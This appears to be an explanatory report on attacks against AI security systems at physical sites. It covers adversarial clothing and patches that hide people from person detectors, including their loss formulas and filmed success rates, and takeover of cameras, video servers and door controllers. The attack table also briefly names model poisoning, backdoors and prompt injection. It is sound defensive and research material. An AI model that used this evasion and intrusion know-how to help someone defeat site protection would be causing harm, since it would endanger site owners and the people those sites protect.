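# Attacks on AI security systems that protect physical sites

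## What an automated site-protection system does and where it can be attacked

A physical protection system is the set of sensors, barriers, software, guards and procedures that a warehouse, airport, power station or data centre uses to detect, delay and respond to an intruder. Machine learning is now used in these systems for judgments that people used to make about what a sensor had picked up. Software detects people in camera images, follows them from frame to frame, compares faces at doors and searches X-ray scans for weapons, and patrol robots use similar software. Attackers can show the software something made to deceive it, such as a printed pattern on a coat, or break into the cameras, servers and accounts around it as they would break into any other computer system.

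The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described detection, delay and response as the three functions of site protection in a 2021 handbook for nuclear sites, and they also apply to less dangerous places. Detection starts when a sensor reacts and ends only when someone has established the cause. Delay is the time an intruder needs to get past fences, walls and locks. Response is the guards' effort to stop the intruder before the theft or sabotage is complete. Delay helps the guards only after the first detection, because they don't set out until then.

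Suppose an intruder needs 180 seconds to get from the fence to a storeroom. In *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*, Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016) modeled such a site and assumed that an operator takes 45 seconds to check an alarm and guards then take another 70 seconds to arrive. If the alarm goes off when the intruder is at the fence, the guards arrive after 115 seconds, with about a minute to spare. If the intruder stays hidden for the first 70 seconds, the guards arrive after 185 seconds, which is too late. An attack on the cameras can therefore succeed by delaying the alarm by a little over a minute.

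### One person crossing a fence at night

A person climbs the fence at two in the morning. A vibration sensor on the fence may react, and the person is in view of a camera with infrared lighting or a thermal camera, which forms its picture from body heat. What the picture can be used for depends on how detailed it is. The IAEA suggests about 25 pixels per metre to detect that something is there, 125 to tell a person from an animal or blowing debris, and 250 to identify an individual. At those levels, someone 1.7 metres tall measures roughly 43, 213 and 425 pixels from head to foot.

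The camera compresses its images and sends them over the site's network to the video management software. This server software collects and records the camera feeds and passes alarms to operators. Compression removes detail, and a crowded network can freeze the picture. Sites typically record between 2 and 30 frames a second. At 10 frames a second, a six-second climb is captured in 60 frames.

Each frame then goes to a detector, a model that draws boxes around people or objects and gives each box a confidence score. The detector may run inside the camera, on a server at the site or in a rented cloud service. A tracker links the boxes across frames into the path of one person. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that evading detection in one frame achieves little if the tracker recovers the person in the next. But *Auditing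 Observation-Quality Shortcuts in the Evaluation of Person-Centered Motion* (2026) lists several ways tracking can fail: missed detections leave gaps, unstable boxes change the crop of the person, and fragmented tracks break the path. The system can then record one climber as three short tracks, none long enough to set off an alarm.

A rule turns the track into an alarm, for example "any person inside the fence between ten at night and six in the morning". Some sites use rules that combine several sensors. *Artificial Intelligence Applications to and Implications for Nuclear Security* (Evans, 2024) contrasts rules that experts write by hand with AI models that learn how to combine the signals. A hand-written rule might require both the fence sensor and the camera to react, which reduces false alarms but also misses more intruders. If each sensor independently detects 90% of intruders, both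 detect only 81%. An attacker who fools the camera also prevents the alarm, even if the fence sensor reacts.

The alarm reaches an operator, who looks at the live video and the footage from the seconds before the alarm. *Introduction to Alarm Assessment* (Furgal, 2008), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides the sequence from sensor signal to interception into seven steps, four of which happen before anyone has seen the intruder. Detection is complete only when the operator has recognised an intrusion, so the chance of detection is the chance that a sensor reacts multiplied by the chance that the operator judges the alarm correctly. For example, if those chances are 0.9 and 0.7, the chance of detection is 0.63.

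A site can have people watch its cameras instead of relying on software, but they often miss intruders when no alarm prompts them. CPNI's *Installing a CCTV system* (2017), guidance from the British government's physical security advisers, lists human watching as one of three ways to monitor cameras, alongside alarm triggers and video analytics, and says an intruder should fill at least a tenth of the screen's height when people do the watching. Furgal gives the usual planning figure for an unaided watcher as a 10 to 20 per cent chance of detection, but notes that the same people assess well once an alarm has shown them where to look. Operators are therefore good at checking the alarms they receive, but are unlikely to notice an intruder if the system raises no alarm.

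### How a score becomes an alarm

A detector is a neural network, a program whose numerical settings come from training on images that people have labeled with the right answers. In a common design, it lays a grid over the image. For each grid position, and at several sizes, it outputs a score between 0 and 1 for "person" and four numbers that define a candidate box. This produces thousands of candidate boxes, nearly all with scores close to zero.

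The software usually draws several candidate boxes around the same person, so it removes duplicates by measuring how much two boxes overlap. The overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes might each measure 50 by 120 pixels, with one 5 pixels further right and 10 pixels lower than the other. They share 45 times 110, or 4,950 pixels, and together cover 7,050, so their overlap is 0.70. If the limit is 0.5, the software treats them as one person, keeps the box with the higher confidence score (0.86) and drops the other (0.79).

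Somebody then has to choose the score at which the system raises an alarm. In the example below, a site's staff stage 20 climbs over a month in which foxes, branches and rain cause 2,000 harmless events. The figures are invented, but the trend they show applies generally.

| Alarm threshold | Staged intruders missed (of 20) | False alarms (of 2,000 harmless events) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 240 |
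| 0.5 | 3 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 10 |

An attacker only has to push a person's detection score below the system's threshold. A pattern that lowers the climber's score from 0.86 to 0.45 hides them at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3. The owner can catch them by lowering the threshold to 0.3, but will then get four times as many false alarms. The same pattern can therefore be reported as a success or a failure, depending on the threshold used. The example pictures in *Panoramic Distortion-Aware Tokenization for Person Detection and Localization in Overhead Fisheye Images* (2025) show every box that scores above 0.3, and a higher threshold would leave some of the people undetected even without an attack.

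A site also cannot copy its threshold from another site. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports that two detectors for drone images, with thresholds set to meet a fixed limit on false alarms, both exceeded that limit at new locations. It also found that a popular benchmark had footage from the same recordings in both its training and test sets. When whole recordings were held back for testing, the estimated share of people detected fell by more than half. The two procedures differed in other ways, so the overlap may not account for the whole drop.

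*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), an audit of software that flags unusual footage, reports a worse figure. With the threshold low enough to catch 90 per cent of the unusual frames, the median was about 31,931 false alarms an hour. At 10 frames a second, that is nearly nine in ten of the hour's 36,000 frames. The count treats every frame as a separate alarm, which no real alarm station would do, and "unusual" is a vaguer target than "person". Still, the result is a reason for caution about laboratory scores that average over all thresholds, because a site has to operate at a single threshold.

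(The IAEA keeps "false alarm" for faults in the equipment and calls an alarm set off by a fox or the wind a nuisance alarm. Machine-learning papers use "false alarm" for both.)

### A face at a door

The chain is shorter at a door. A camera at head height takes a picture, a detector finds the face, and a second network turns the face into a template, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred. Training makes the network produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The system stores a template for each employee when they enroll, and the face matcher compares the new template with the stored one.

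Suppose each template has only three numbers. The stored template is (0.8, 0.6, 0.0), and today's picture of the same employee gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.0). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products gives 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. A stranger whose picture gives (0.0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36. With a match threshold of 0.6, the employee passes and the stranger does not. A higher threshold would keep out more strangers but also lock out more employees when their pictures match less well. This is the same tradeoff as in the fence problem, but in the opposite direction.

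The more templates the system searches, the more likely it is to match a stranger by accident. The matcher makes a single comparison if the visitor first shows a card, but without one it may compare the face with everyone on file. If a stranger matches a given template by accident once in 100,000 tries, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of matching at least one of 1,000 employees is about 1 per cent.

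A match only indicates who the visitor seems to be. The access control system consists of the database, controllers and readers that decide which doors open for whom. It looks up whether the matched person may enter now, releases the lock and records the event. At some sites, an operator also compares a stored photograph with the live picture before opening the last door.

### What attackers want

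An attacker's most obvious aim is to pass undetected, by keeping the detector's score below the threshold or the track too broken to trigger the rule. An adversarial example is an input made to cause a model to err. An adversarial patch is a printed or worn pattern that has this effect when a camera sees it, with colours computed to lower the score. Such a pattern should be compared with ordinary dull clothing, which can also make a person hard to detect even though it isn't designed to fool a detector. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* reports a field test in which, with the drone at 60 metres or higher, both detectors rarely included a motionless person in earth tones among their 16 best candidates, but often included the same person in a bright vest. Detecting people is harder from a drone looking down than from a fence camera.

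An attacker at a door usually wants to pass as someone else, so they have to raise the score against one particular employee from the stranger's 0.36 to over 0.6. A presentation attack does this by showing the sensor a photograph, mask or other artefact in place of a live person. The American standards institute NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, also describes printed spectacle frames that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for another person or fail to recognise them.

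An attacker can target a system's operators by flooding them with false alarms. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe attacks that fill a system with ghost detections, in which it draws boxes where there is no one. How much damage this could do depends on staffing. In the Sandia model, Bandlow and colleagues simulated a site with 272 sensors that produced 2,720 alarms a day at their most sensitive setting. Each alarm took 46 seconds to handle, including one second to switch tasks, for a total of almost 35 hours of work a day. With one operator, the chance of stopping an intruder in time fell to zero; in the best design, with three operators, it was 0.9992. The values were illustrative because the researchers had no data from working alarm stations. The alarms in the model were accidental, but deliberate ones would lengthen the queue in the same way.

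Finally, an attacker may want to watch through the site's own cameras to learn when the guards change shifts or whether a door has been left open. The system's AI models still work correctly, and it still raises every alarm it should. NIST treats break-ins to the platforms that AI systems run on as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity, so a list of attacks on AI would omit this aim.

### Where they can reach the chain

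| Point on the chain | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|
| Scene | Wear an adversarial patch, or hold a photograph up to a door camera |
| Sensor | Cover, dazzle or turn the camera |
| Device | Take over a camera, recorder or door controller, for instance by an authentication bypass (a software flaw that lets someone in without valid credentials); replace the camera's signal with other footage before the software receives it (video injection) |
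| Server or cloud account | Switch off alarms, unlock doors, watch or delete recordings across the whole site |
| Model | Corrupt it through its training data (poisoning), or plant a hidden fault that a chosen trigger activates (a backdoor); where a language model reads the footage, place text or imagery in view that it takes as an instruction (prompt injection) |
| Operator | Cause so many false alarms that real ones wait or go unanswered |

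Security engineers use the term "cyber-enabled physical attack" when a break-in to the digital protection makes a physical intrusion easier. The attacks in the table differ in how much of the site they affect. An adversarial patch helps one person, and only in front of the cameras that view it, whereas a stolen administrator's account may give access to every camera and door.

Even covering a lens, the crudest attack in the table, is hard to guard against cheaply. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) presents software that detects a blocked view and raised no false alarms in 9.09 camera-hours of public footage. At 95 per cent confidence, a test that short is compatible with up to 7.9 false alarms per camera per day. On a site with 300 cameras, that upper limit is 2,370 a day, more than the 1,920 that one operator could check in 24 hours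 at 45 seconds each. The true rate may be far lower, but finding out would take much longer recordings.

Attacks on the model's judgement depend heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack is designed with full knowledge of the target model, and NIST treats it as a worst-case test. A black-box attack is designed without access to the model's internals, often by sending the model many inputs and studying its outputs; recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 inputs. An attacker outside the fence can seldom show the site's detector that many images and read its scores. They are more likely to design the pattern on their own model and rely on transfer, which is the success of an attack designed on one model against a different model. If the site has a defence, the most relevant test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

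Studies report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended error, but a trial may be a single frame in one study and a whole walk past the camera in another. If a climber appears in 60 frames, a pattern that hides its wearer in 80 per cent of them leaves 12 in which the detector still finds a person, which may be enough for a tracker to follow the climber.

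People disagree about where the danger lies. One view is that crafted patterns can hide people from security cameras, so the AI model itself is the weak point. Another is that ordinary hacking of devices, servers and accounts is the greater danger, because it is easier and reaches further than any pattern. A third is that layered protection, with different sensors, barriers and people checking one another, limits what either kind of attack can achieve.

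## The case that crafted patterns can hide people from security cameras

Developers usually test a detector by counting how many people it finds in photographs of everyday activity. Researchers who see the AI model as the weak point of site protection argue that this test leaves out anyone who is trying to hide. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) of KU Leuven pointed out that test sets do not typically contain images designed to mislead the detector. They thought this was fine for software that detects falls by elderly people, but a real problem for cameras meant to prevent break-ins.

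A detector can be accurate on ordinary people and still fail on a pattern designed to fool it, because its training photographs cover only a tiny part of the images a camera could capture. A pattern of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values. An attacker with a copy of the detector can search by computer for a combination of these values that makes the "person" score drop sharply, and an ordinary test would almost never include that combination.

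### How the 2019 patch works

Earlier researchers had used printed patterns to hide stop signs from detectors. Stop signs all have the same shape and nearly the same colour, so it is easy to work out where the pattern will sit. People differ in clothes, skin colour, size and pose, and they may face the camera or walk away from it. Thys and colleagues wanted a single pattern, printed on a board about 40 centimetres square, that would hide anyone who held it.

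The researchers attacked YOLOv2, a popular detector that examines the whole image in one pass. It divides the image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and proposes five candidate boxes per cell, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels produces 13 × 13 × 5, or 845, boxes. Each box gets an object score, for whether it contains anything, and a set of class scores, for what that thing might be, such as a person or a dog. The attack was white-box, so the researchers could calculate how each pixel affected the scores.

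The researchers began with a patch of random colours and a public collection of pedestrian photographs called Inria. The detector marked the people in each photograph, and software pasted the patch onto the middle of every marked person. The software first rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, changed its size, brightness and contrast at random, and added noise. It then ran the detector on the altered photographs and worked backwards through the network to find whether slightly raising or lowering the value of each pixel in the patch would reduce the detector's score. It adjusted the pixels, leaving the detector unchanged, and repeated the process many times on more people.

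The random changes are meant to keep the patch working once it is printed and filmed. A patch tuned to one exact picture could fail if its holder tilted it or the light changed. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation, because the software minimises the average score over many changes instead of the score for one image.

The number that the software tries to make as small as possible is called the loss. Thys and colleagues built theirs from three terms:

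L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

The last term is the detection term. It is the highest object score among all n boxes in the image:

L_obj = max(p_obj1, p_obj2, …, p_objn)

The software lowers the highest box score rather than the average, because one remaining box is enough to raise an alarm. Once another box has the highest score, the software starts lowering that one.

The first term, the non-printability score, measures how far the patch's colours are from colours that a printer can produce:

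L_nps = Σ min |p − c|

For each pixel in the patch, the software finds the nearest printable colour and adds the difference to a total penalty. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.95 and the nearest printable value is 0.85, the software adds 0.10. Without this penalty, the patch might depend on colours that come out differently on paper.

The middle term, total variation, measures smoothness by comparing each pixel with the one below it and the one to its right:

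L_tv = Σ √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²)

A pixel of 0.9 whose two neighbours are both 0.1 adds √(0.64 + 0.64), or about 1.13, to this term. If all three have the same value, the pixel adds nothing. The term discourages fine speckle, which a camera a few metres away would tend to blur. The researchers set the weights α and β by trial, and these control how much hiding power the software may give up for a patch that prints well and looks smooth.

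Thys and colleagues tried three versions of the detection term: the object score, the class score for "person", and the two multiplied together. They tested each patch by pasting it onto people in photographs they had not used to make it, with the detector's threshold set at 0.4.

| Patch pasted onto each person | Share of people still detected (recall) |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
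| Made to lower the class score | 77.58% |
| Made to lower object score × class score | 39.31% |
| Made to lower the object score | 26.46% |

YOLOv2 scores 100% in the first row because the researchers counted its own boxes on the untouched photographs as the right answers, so that figure doesn't measure its accuracy. The random-noise patch is the more useful comparison. It hid about 13% of people just by covering part of the body with a meaningless square, while the best patch hid almost 74%.

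Lowering the class score worked badly because the detector tended to recognise something else instead. One patch made with the combined score came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. The researchers expected such a patch to fail on detectors not trained to recognise teddy bears. Lowering the object score avoids this problem because it makes the detector less likely to find anything there.

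All these figures come from patches that software pasted into images. Thys and colleagues also printed the best patch and filmed people holding it, but they reported no success rate. They wrote that it seemed "to work quite well" and that holding it in the correct position was quite important. That evidence is thin, and few intruders could climb a fence while holding a board to their chest. The researchers suggested that a T-shirt printed with the patch might also work if someone could simulate how the cloth moves.

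### From a flat board to a T-shirt

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built that simulation in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*. They first used the 2019 method to make a pattern for a shirt and filmed a person walking in it. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of frames. Unlike a board, a shirt wrinkles and stretches with every step, and the 2019 method had never shown the detector a wrinkled patch.

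To measure the wrinkles, the researchers filmed someone walking in a T-shirt with a printed checkerboard. The corners of the squares are easy to find in each frame, so software could record how far each had moved between one frame and another. A formula called a thin plate spline then estimated how the cloth between the corners had moved:

Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ·U(rᵢ), where U(r) = r² log r

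Here p is a point on the shirt with coordinates x and y, rᵢ is its distance from corner i, and Δ is how far the point moves. The software calculates the horizontal and vertical movements separately. The first three terms shift, turn or stretch the whole pattern, while the sum bends it around individual corners. The software sets the numbers a and c so that the corners land where the camera recorded them.

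While optimising the new pattern, the researchers bent it in these ways and applied the usual random changes. They also replaced the printability term with a model of how each screen colour looks after printing and filming. They trained the pattern on 40 short videos from four places, with 2,003 frames in total, and tested it in simulation on 10 more videos. For the physical test, they printed the shirt and recorded 24 new videos of two or three people walking, one of whom wore it.

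The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded. Faster R-CNN is a slower kind of detector that first picks out regions that might contain an object, then classifies each one. The researchers made a separate pattern for each detector.

| Method used to make the shirt pattern | YOLOv2, simulated | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, simulated | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
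| 2019 patch method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New method without the cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New method with the cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Modeling the cloth raised the success rate in the filmed tests by about 20 percentage points. But the finished shirt's success rate was still lower than in simulation, by 17 points on YOLOv2 and 14 on Faster R-CNN, even though the researchers had tried to model both the cloth and the printing.

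The threshold also helped the attack, because Xu and colleagues counted a detection only if the score was at least 0.7. A wearer who scored 0.6 counted as hidden. Against YOLOv2, the shirt worked in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place, 53% when they crouched and 32% when they sat. Its success rate dropped sharply once the wearer turned about 30 degrees from the camera, because part of the pattern was then out of sight.

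### A texture that works from several angles

An intruder in a patterned T-shirt cannot count on facing the camera, so the camera may see only part of the pattern. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem. Printing the same patch many times over a garment does not solve it, because the camera tends to see the right half of one copy next to the left half of another, and neither half works well alone. The researchers therefore designed a texture in which any visible piece should lower the detector's score.

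They did this in two stages. First they trained a small neural network to produce patterns of any size, and tested random pieces of its output against the detector. Then they kept that network fixed and searched for the best repeating unit. The software treated the unit's left edge as joined to its right edge and its top as joined to its bottom, so a piece cut across a join had to work as well as one from the middle.

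In simulation, the new texture was no stronger than the 2019 patch. Hu and colleagues measured both by the detector's average precision, which summarises its performance over all thresholds and equals 1 when it finds everyone without false alarms. The complete 2019 patch reduced YOLOv2's average precision to 0.352, and random pieces of the new texture reduced it to 0.362. But random pieces of a cloth covered in copies of the 2019 patch reduced it only to 0.827.

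The new texture outperformed a single 2019 patch in a filmed test. Three people wore each garment and turned slowly in a circle, two metres from a camera at a height of 1.38 metres, once indoors and once outdoors. This gave six videos and 192 frames per garment. YOLOv2's average precision was 0.995 with the patch on the clothing, so the patch did almost nothing when seen from all sides. Average precision was 0.359 with the new texture.

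Hu and colleagues also averaged the attack success rate over nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, so their figures do not depend on the choice of a single threshold. A dress with the texture hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 89% of frames, a T-shirt in 77% and a skirt in only 29%. A garment with random colours hid its wearer in 9%. The texture's success rate was 93% against Faster R-CNN and 70% against YOLOv3, although the researchers halved the image size for the YOLOv3 test. The clothing worked almost perfectly from the front and back and less well from the side, where the camera sees less cloth. The camera was also at about chest height, which favours the attacker because security cameras usually look down from a wall or pole.

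### The strongest clothing of 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually design the pattern on a three-dimensional computer model of a dressed person. The software shows the detector this figure from many directions, then works backwards from the detector's score to adjust the cloth's colours. *UV-Attack* (2025) also varies the figure's pose so that the pattern works as the wearer moves. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) lowers the confidence score as in 2019, but its loss also shifts the detector's boxes and disrupts the step that removes duplicate boxes. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) extends the idea to clothing that also targets thermal cameras.

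In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported one of the highest success rates in filmed tests. Their shirt and trousers hid the wearer from an ordinary Faster R-CNN detector in 96% of frames, with a threshold of 0.5. While designing the pattern, they shifted it at random across the simulated body to reduce the effect of small tailoring errors and differences in body shape. Two volunteers, both at least 178 centimetres tall, turned in circles four metres from the camera. The reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers of frames out of 128, which suggests a small test. The researchers did not try to make the clothes look natural.

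A turning volunteer shows how well clothing works from different sides, but an intruder has to stay hidden while walking. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) designed a shirt, trousers and hat for this purpose in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*. Their loss covers a whole walking sequence and gives the most weight to the frames in which the detector is most confident:

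L_seq = Σ wₜL(xₜ), where wₜ is proportional to exp(2L(xₜ))

L(xₜ) is the detector's score for the person in frame t, and the weights add up to 1. In a two-frame sequence with scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the first frame would get about 80% of the weight. The software therefore gives the most weight to the frames in which the wearer is most likely to be detected.

The outfit succeeded against YOLOv3 in 94.7% of frames in simulation and 86.2% on film. Zhou and colleagues set the detection threshold at 0.3, a much harder test for the attacker than the 0.7 that Xu and colleagues used in 2020. They filmed from 12 directions with a camera 2.5 to 3 metres high, closer to where a security camera would hang. Without the hat, the success rate on film fell to 61.7%. The researchers suggest that detectors rely heavily on the head to recognise a person.

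The wearer went undetected throughout 73.6% of simulated clips but only 39.6% of filmed ones. The supplement lists 48 filmed clips for the complete outfit, so the wearer stayed hidden throughout about 19 of them, and each clip lasted only about three seconds. If each frame had an independent 86% chance of hiding the wearer, hardly anyone would stay hidden for all 180 frames of a clip. The failures must therefore have clustered, with the outfit working throughout some walks and failing repeatedly in others. To rely on the outfit, an intruder would need to know in advance whether it would work throughout their walk.

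Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing specifically to evade cameras mounted high above streets and roads. *AdvSerial* uses a loss function that rewards long unbroken runs of missed frames. When filmed, the clothing succeeded against YOLOv5 74.8% of the time and lowered the detector's average confidence from 84% to 39%. A site that accepts detections at 30% confidence or higher might therefore still catch many wearers.

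The newest clothing looks like military camouflage. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) assembled the pattern in *AdvTiles* from a set of 76 small tiles. The software learns the shape of each tile's blotches and where each tile should go on the clothes. The loss has separate terms for matching the tiles' edges, avoiding visible seams and using a variety of tiles, in place of the single smoothness term used in 2019. The clothing succeeded in 97.5% of simulated trials against YOLOv5, and its success rate in the filmed test exceeded 90% from most angles. Its resemblance to camouflage does not explain the result, because ordinary camouflage had almost no effect on film.

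### How much the patterns have improved

The comparison in *AdvTiles* suggests that much of the progress since 2019 has come from covering more of the body. In the simulated test, the 2019 patch hid 12.6% of figures, no better than random camouflage at 12.8%. When Wang and colleagues repeated the patch over the whole outfit, it hid 62.1%. Repeating Hu and colleagues' texture over the whole outfit raised its rate from 39.1% to 96.9%, almost level with the tiles. The main advantage of the tiles may therefore be that they look more like something a person would wear.

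Results for older patterns also vary widely between studies. Hu and colleagues' texture hid its wearers from Faster R-CNN in 93% of frames in their own filmed test, but *VFACamou* (2026) reports 12% for it against the same type of detector. Zhou and colleagues measured 81% in simulation against YOLOv3. The garments, thresholds and viewing angles differed, and a pattern made for one detector often does worse on another. Researchers presenting a new method also have little reason to find the best settings for an old one. A new pattern's advantage over older ones is therefore weaker evidence than its own filmed result.

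An attack with a high success rate might still set off an alarm. Most of these studies count a frame as a success if no sufficiently confident box matches the wearer's position, even if the detector draws a "person" box somewhere else. In *AdvTiles*, a rival pattern called AdvReal, repeated over the whole outfit, hid 97.2% of figures. But based on the published results, the detector also drew roughly 370 false "person" boxes in 1,216 test images. The paper's own tile pattern caused about 90, though this varied considerably between runs. An alarm rule such as "any person inside the fence" would respond to a false box just as it would to a correct one.

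### Tests of detectors, not of guarded sites

The evidence indicates that someone with a copy of a detector can design clothing that makes it miss the wearer in most frames at a distance of a few metres. The clothing still works when the pattern is printed and sewn into a garment, and when the wearer is walking. Several groups have filmed this with different garments and detectors, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. The effect weakens with distance and against detectors the attacker has not studied, and a system's owner may be able to counter it by retraining the detector on such patterns.

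The researchers' conclusion about security is more cautious than some of their titles. Thys and colleagues wrote that security systems with similar detectors "might be vulnerable". They and the later clothing researchers ran recorded images through detectors on a computer. They did not test the patterns at a fence with other sensors, with a detector connected to an alarm, or with an operator checking the video. An operator may notice a person in brightly patterned clothes before anything else, even if YOLOv2 fails to detect them.

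The strongest reason to take the patterns seriously, however, is that without an alarm the operator may never look. But a pattern has to prevent the alarm for long enough. In the example at the start of the report, the intruder had to stay hidden for 70 seconds to beat the guards, more than 20 times the length of Zhou and colleagues' filmed clips. Huang and colleagues write that earlier patches have had much less effect on working surveillance systems than expected, and that the patches do not reliably keep a person hidden over continuous video.

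## The case that ordinary hacking is the greater danger

An intruder can get past a detector without fooling it, by finding a camera that still has its factory password, a server that hasn't been updated, or an employee who will install a fake update. People who consider ordinary hacking the greater danger argue that attackers take the easiest route to their goal, and that exploiting a weak password or an unpatched server is easier than making a pattern that may hide its wearer from the detector for only a few seconds.

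### Why attackers would avoid the AI model

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised a large body of research on defending AI models against image changes too small for people to notice. That research often used the example of a slightly altered stop sign that a self-driving car would misread. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could simply knock the sign over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

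Their other examples are closer to site protection. At a gate where a guard and face recognition software both check visitors, patterned spectacles may fool the software but not the guard, so an attacker would prefer a disguise that fools both. If a person later reviews a traffic camera's photographs, a driver gains little from making the camera misread a number plate and would rather make the plate unreadable to people too.

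Gilmer and colleagues also tested a model that reads handwritten digits and had been trained to withstand small, calculated changes to the image. An attacker who knew nothing about how the model worked could fool it by drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, after a median of six tries. A model trained to resist sophisticated attacks can therefore still be vulnerable to simple ones.

The criticism applies only partly to adversarial clothing, because its designers don't try to make the patterns invisible. But the question about cost remains. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that economics drives the choices of both attackers and defenders. (The gradients in the title are the calculations that show an attacker how to change each pixel.) Security measures work by making an attack take more time and money, or by making the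 consequences of failure worse.

Guards might catch someone climbing a fence on the first failed attempt, whereas someone guessing passwords from another country can fail many times with little risk of arrest. Zhou and colleagues' outfit kept its wearer hidden from start to finish in only about two in five filmed clips, so an intruder would need about 2.5 attempts on average to get through a single three-second stretch unseen.

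Few researchers have measured how much money or time these attacks take. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found only three that gave a cost in money. None counted people's time. Researchers often count queries instead (the inputs an attacker sends to the model), but this can mislead. In a 2021 competition to get fake login pages past seven detectors, the winning pair needed 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42, while a person working alone needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see how their rivals did, so the dates exaggerate the difference in effort. Still, the claim that hacking takes less money and time than designing a pattern rests more on reasoning than on direct comparison.

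### What attackers have done to other AI systems

Evidence from other fields supports the argument. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

The researchers then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which examines pictures of web pages to find fake login pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated or resembled the most commonly targeted websites. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, then studied those in detail. In 25 cases the attacker had changed the style of the imitated company's name, in 23 the logo was blurry, and in 20 the image was cropped. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and none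 requires calculations on a model.

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues collected 32 security incidents involving AI systems. Many resulted from a failure to follow ordinary good security and privacy practices. The incidents were not specifically about cameras, but they suggest that attackers keep using their existing methods after an AI model is added to a system.

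*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that looks for intruders in network traffic, also states that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade detection. It takes this claim from Apruzzese and colleagues, so this is not a separate finding.

### What past attacks cannot show

Studies of past attacks cannot show what capable attackers will do next. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that powerful attackers may turn to AI models in future. On a poster about the paper, they add that some attackers may already be using gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

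The phishing study could also have missed the best attacks, because it sampled pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would have classified a very well-crafted page as harmless with high confidence, so the company would have had no reason to send it to an analyst. Cameras have the same problem. If a pattern works, no alarm goes off, and the site's owner may never learn how the intruder got in. Grosse and colleagues add that few incidents become public, and that the published reports leave out information needed to work out the attackers' goals.

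The effort each kind of attack takes may also change. Designing a pattern takes expertise, but anyone with a printer can copy a finished one. In their joint paper, Gilmer and most of his co-authors argued that a model that makes more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, another co-author, disagreed and thought it also matters whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. If one pattern reliably deceived a detector in use at a thousand sites, its designer could use it at all of them without repeating the work. Owners who improve their passwords and update their servers also make hacking harder, so patterns become more attractive by comparison.

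These possibilities are a good reason to keep testing AI models, but they don't show that attackers will switch to patterns. Attackers with more skill and money can also find new flaws in ordinary software. Gilmer and colleagues recommend that researchers consider future threats but give priority to situations that real systems face.

### What an attacker gains from each part

An attacker who controls a single camera can watch its video, stop it or replace it. If the detector runs inside the camera, the attacker may be able to turn off the detector without interrupting the video. The direct damage is limited to what that camera can see, but the camera may also give the attacker a way into the rest of the network.

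An attacker who controls the management server, which runs the video management software, also controls every camera on the site and the rules for raising an alarm. Clem, Atkins and colleagues (2017), in *Potential Weaknesses in the Cyber Systems of High-Security Physical Protection Systems*, point out that an attacker who controls the central servers could send operators false information or destroy stored data. They also note that these servers run common operating systems, so an attacker can exploit published flaws without knowing much about physical security.

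Some vendors run the management software in their own cloud. Sites then have no server to maintain, but the vendor's systems may hold the video and settings of many customers. An attacker who obtained a powerful enough account there could reach all those sites without breaking into each one. What the attacker could do would depend on how the vendor separates its customers and which of its staff can open customers' video.

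A door controller is a small computer that releases a lock when someone presents a valid card, code or face. It often keeps its own copy of the access list so that the door still works if the network fails. An attacker who takes over the controller could open the door without a valid card, so at an unguarded door they may not need to deceive the face recognition software. They could also lock employees out or make the controller report that the door is closed when it is open.

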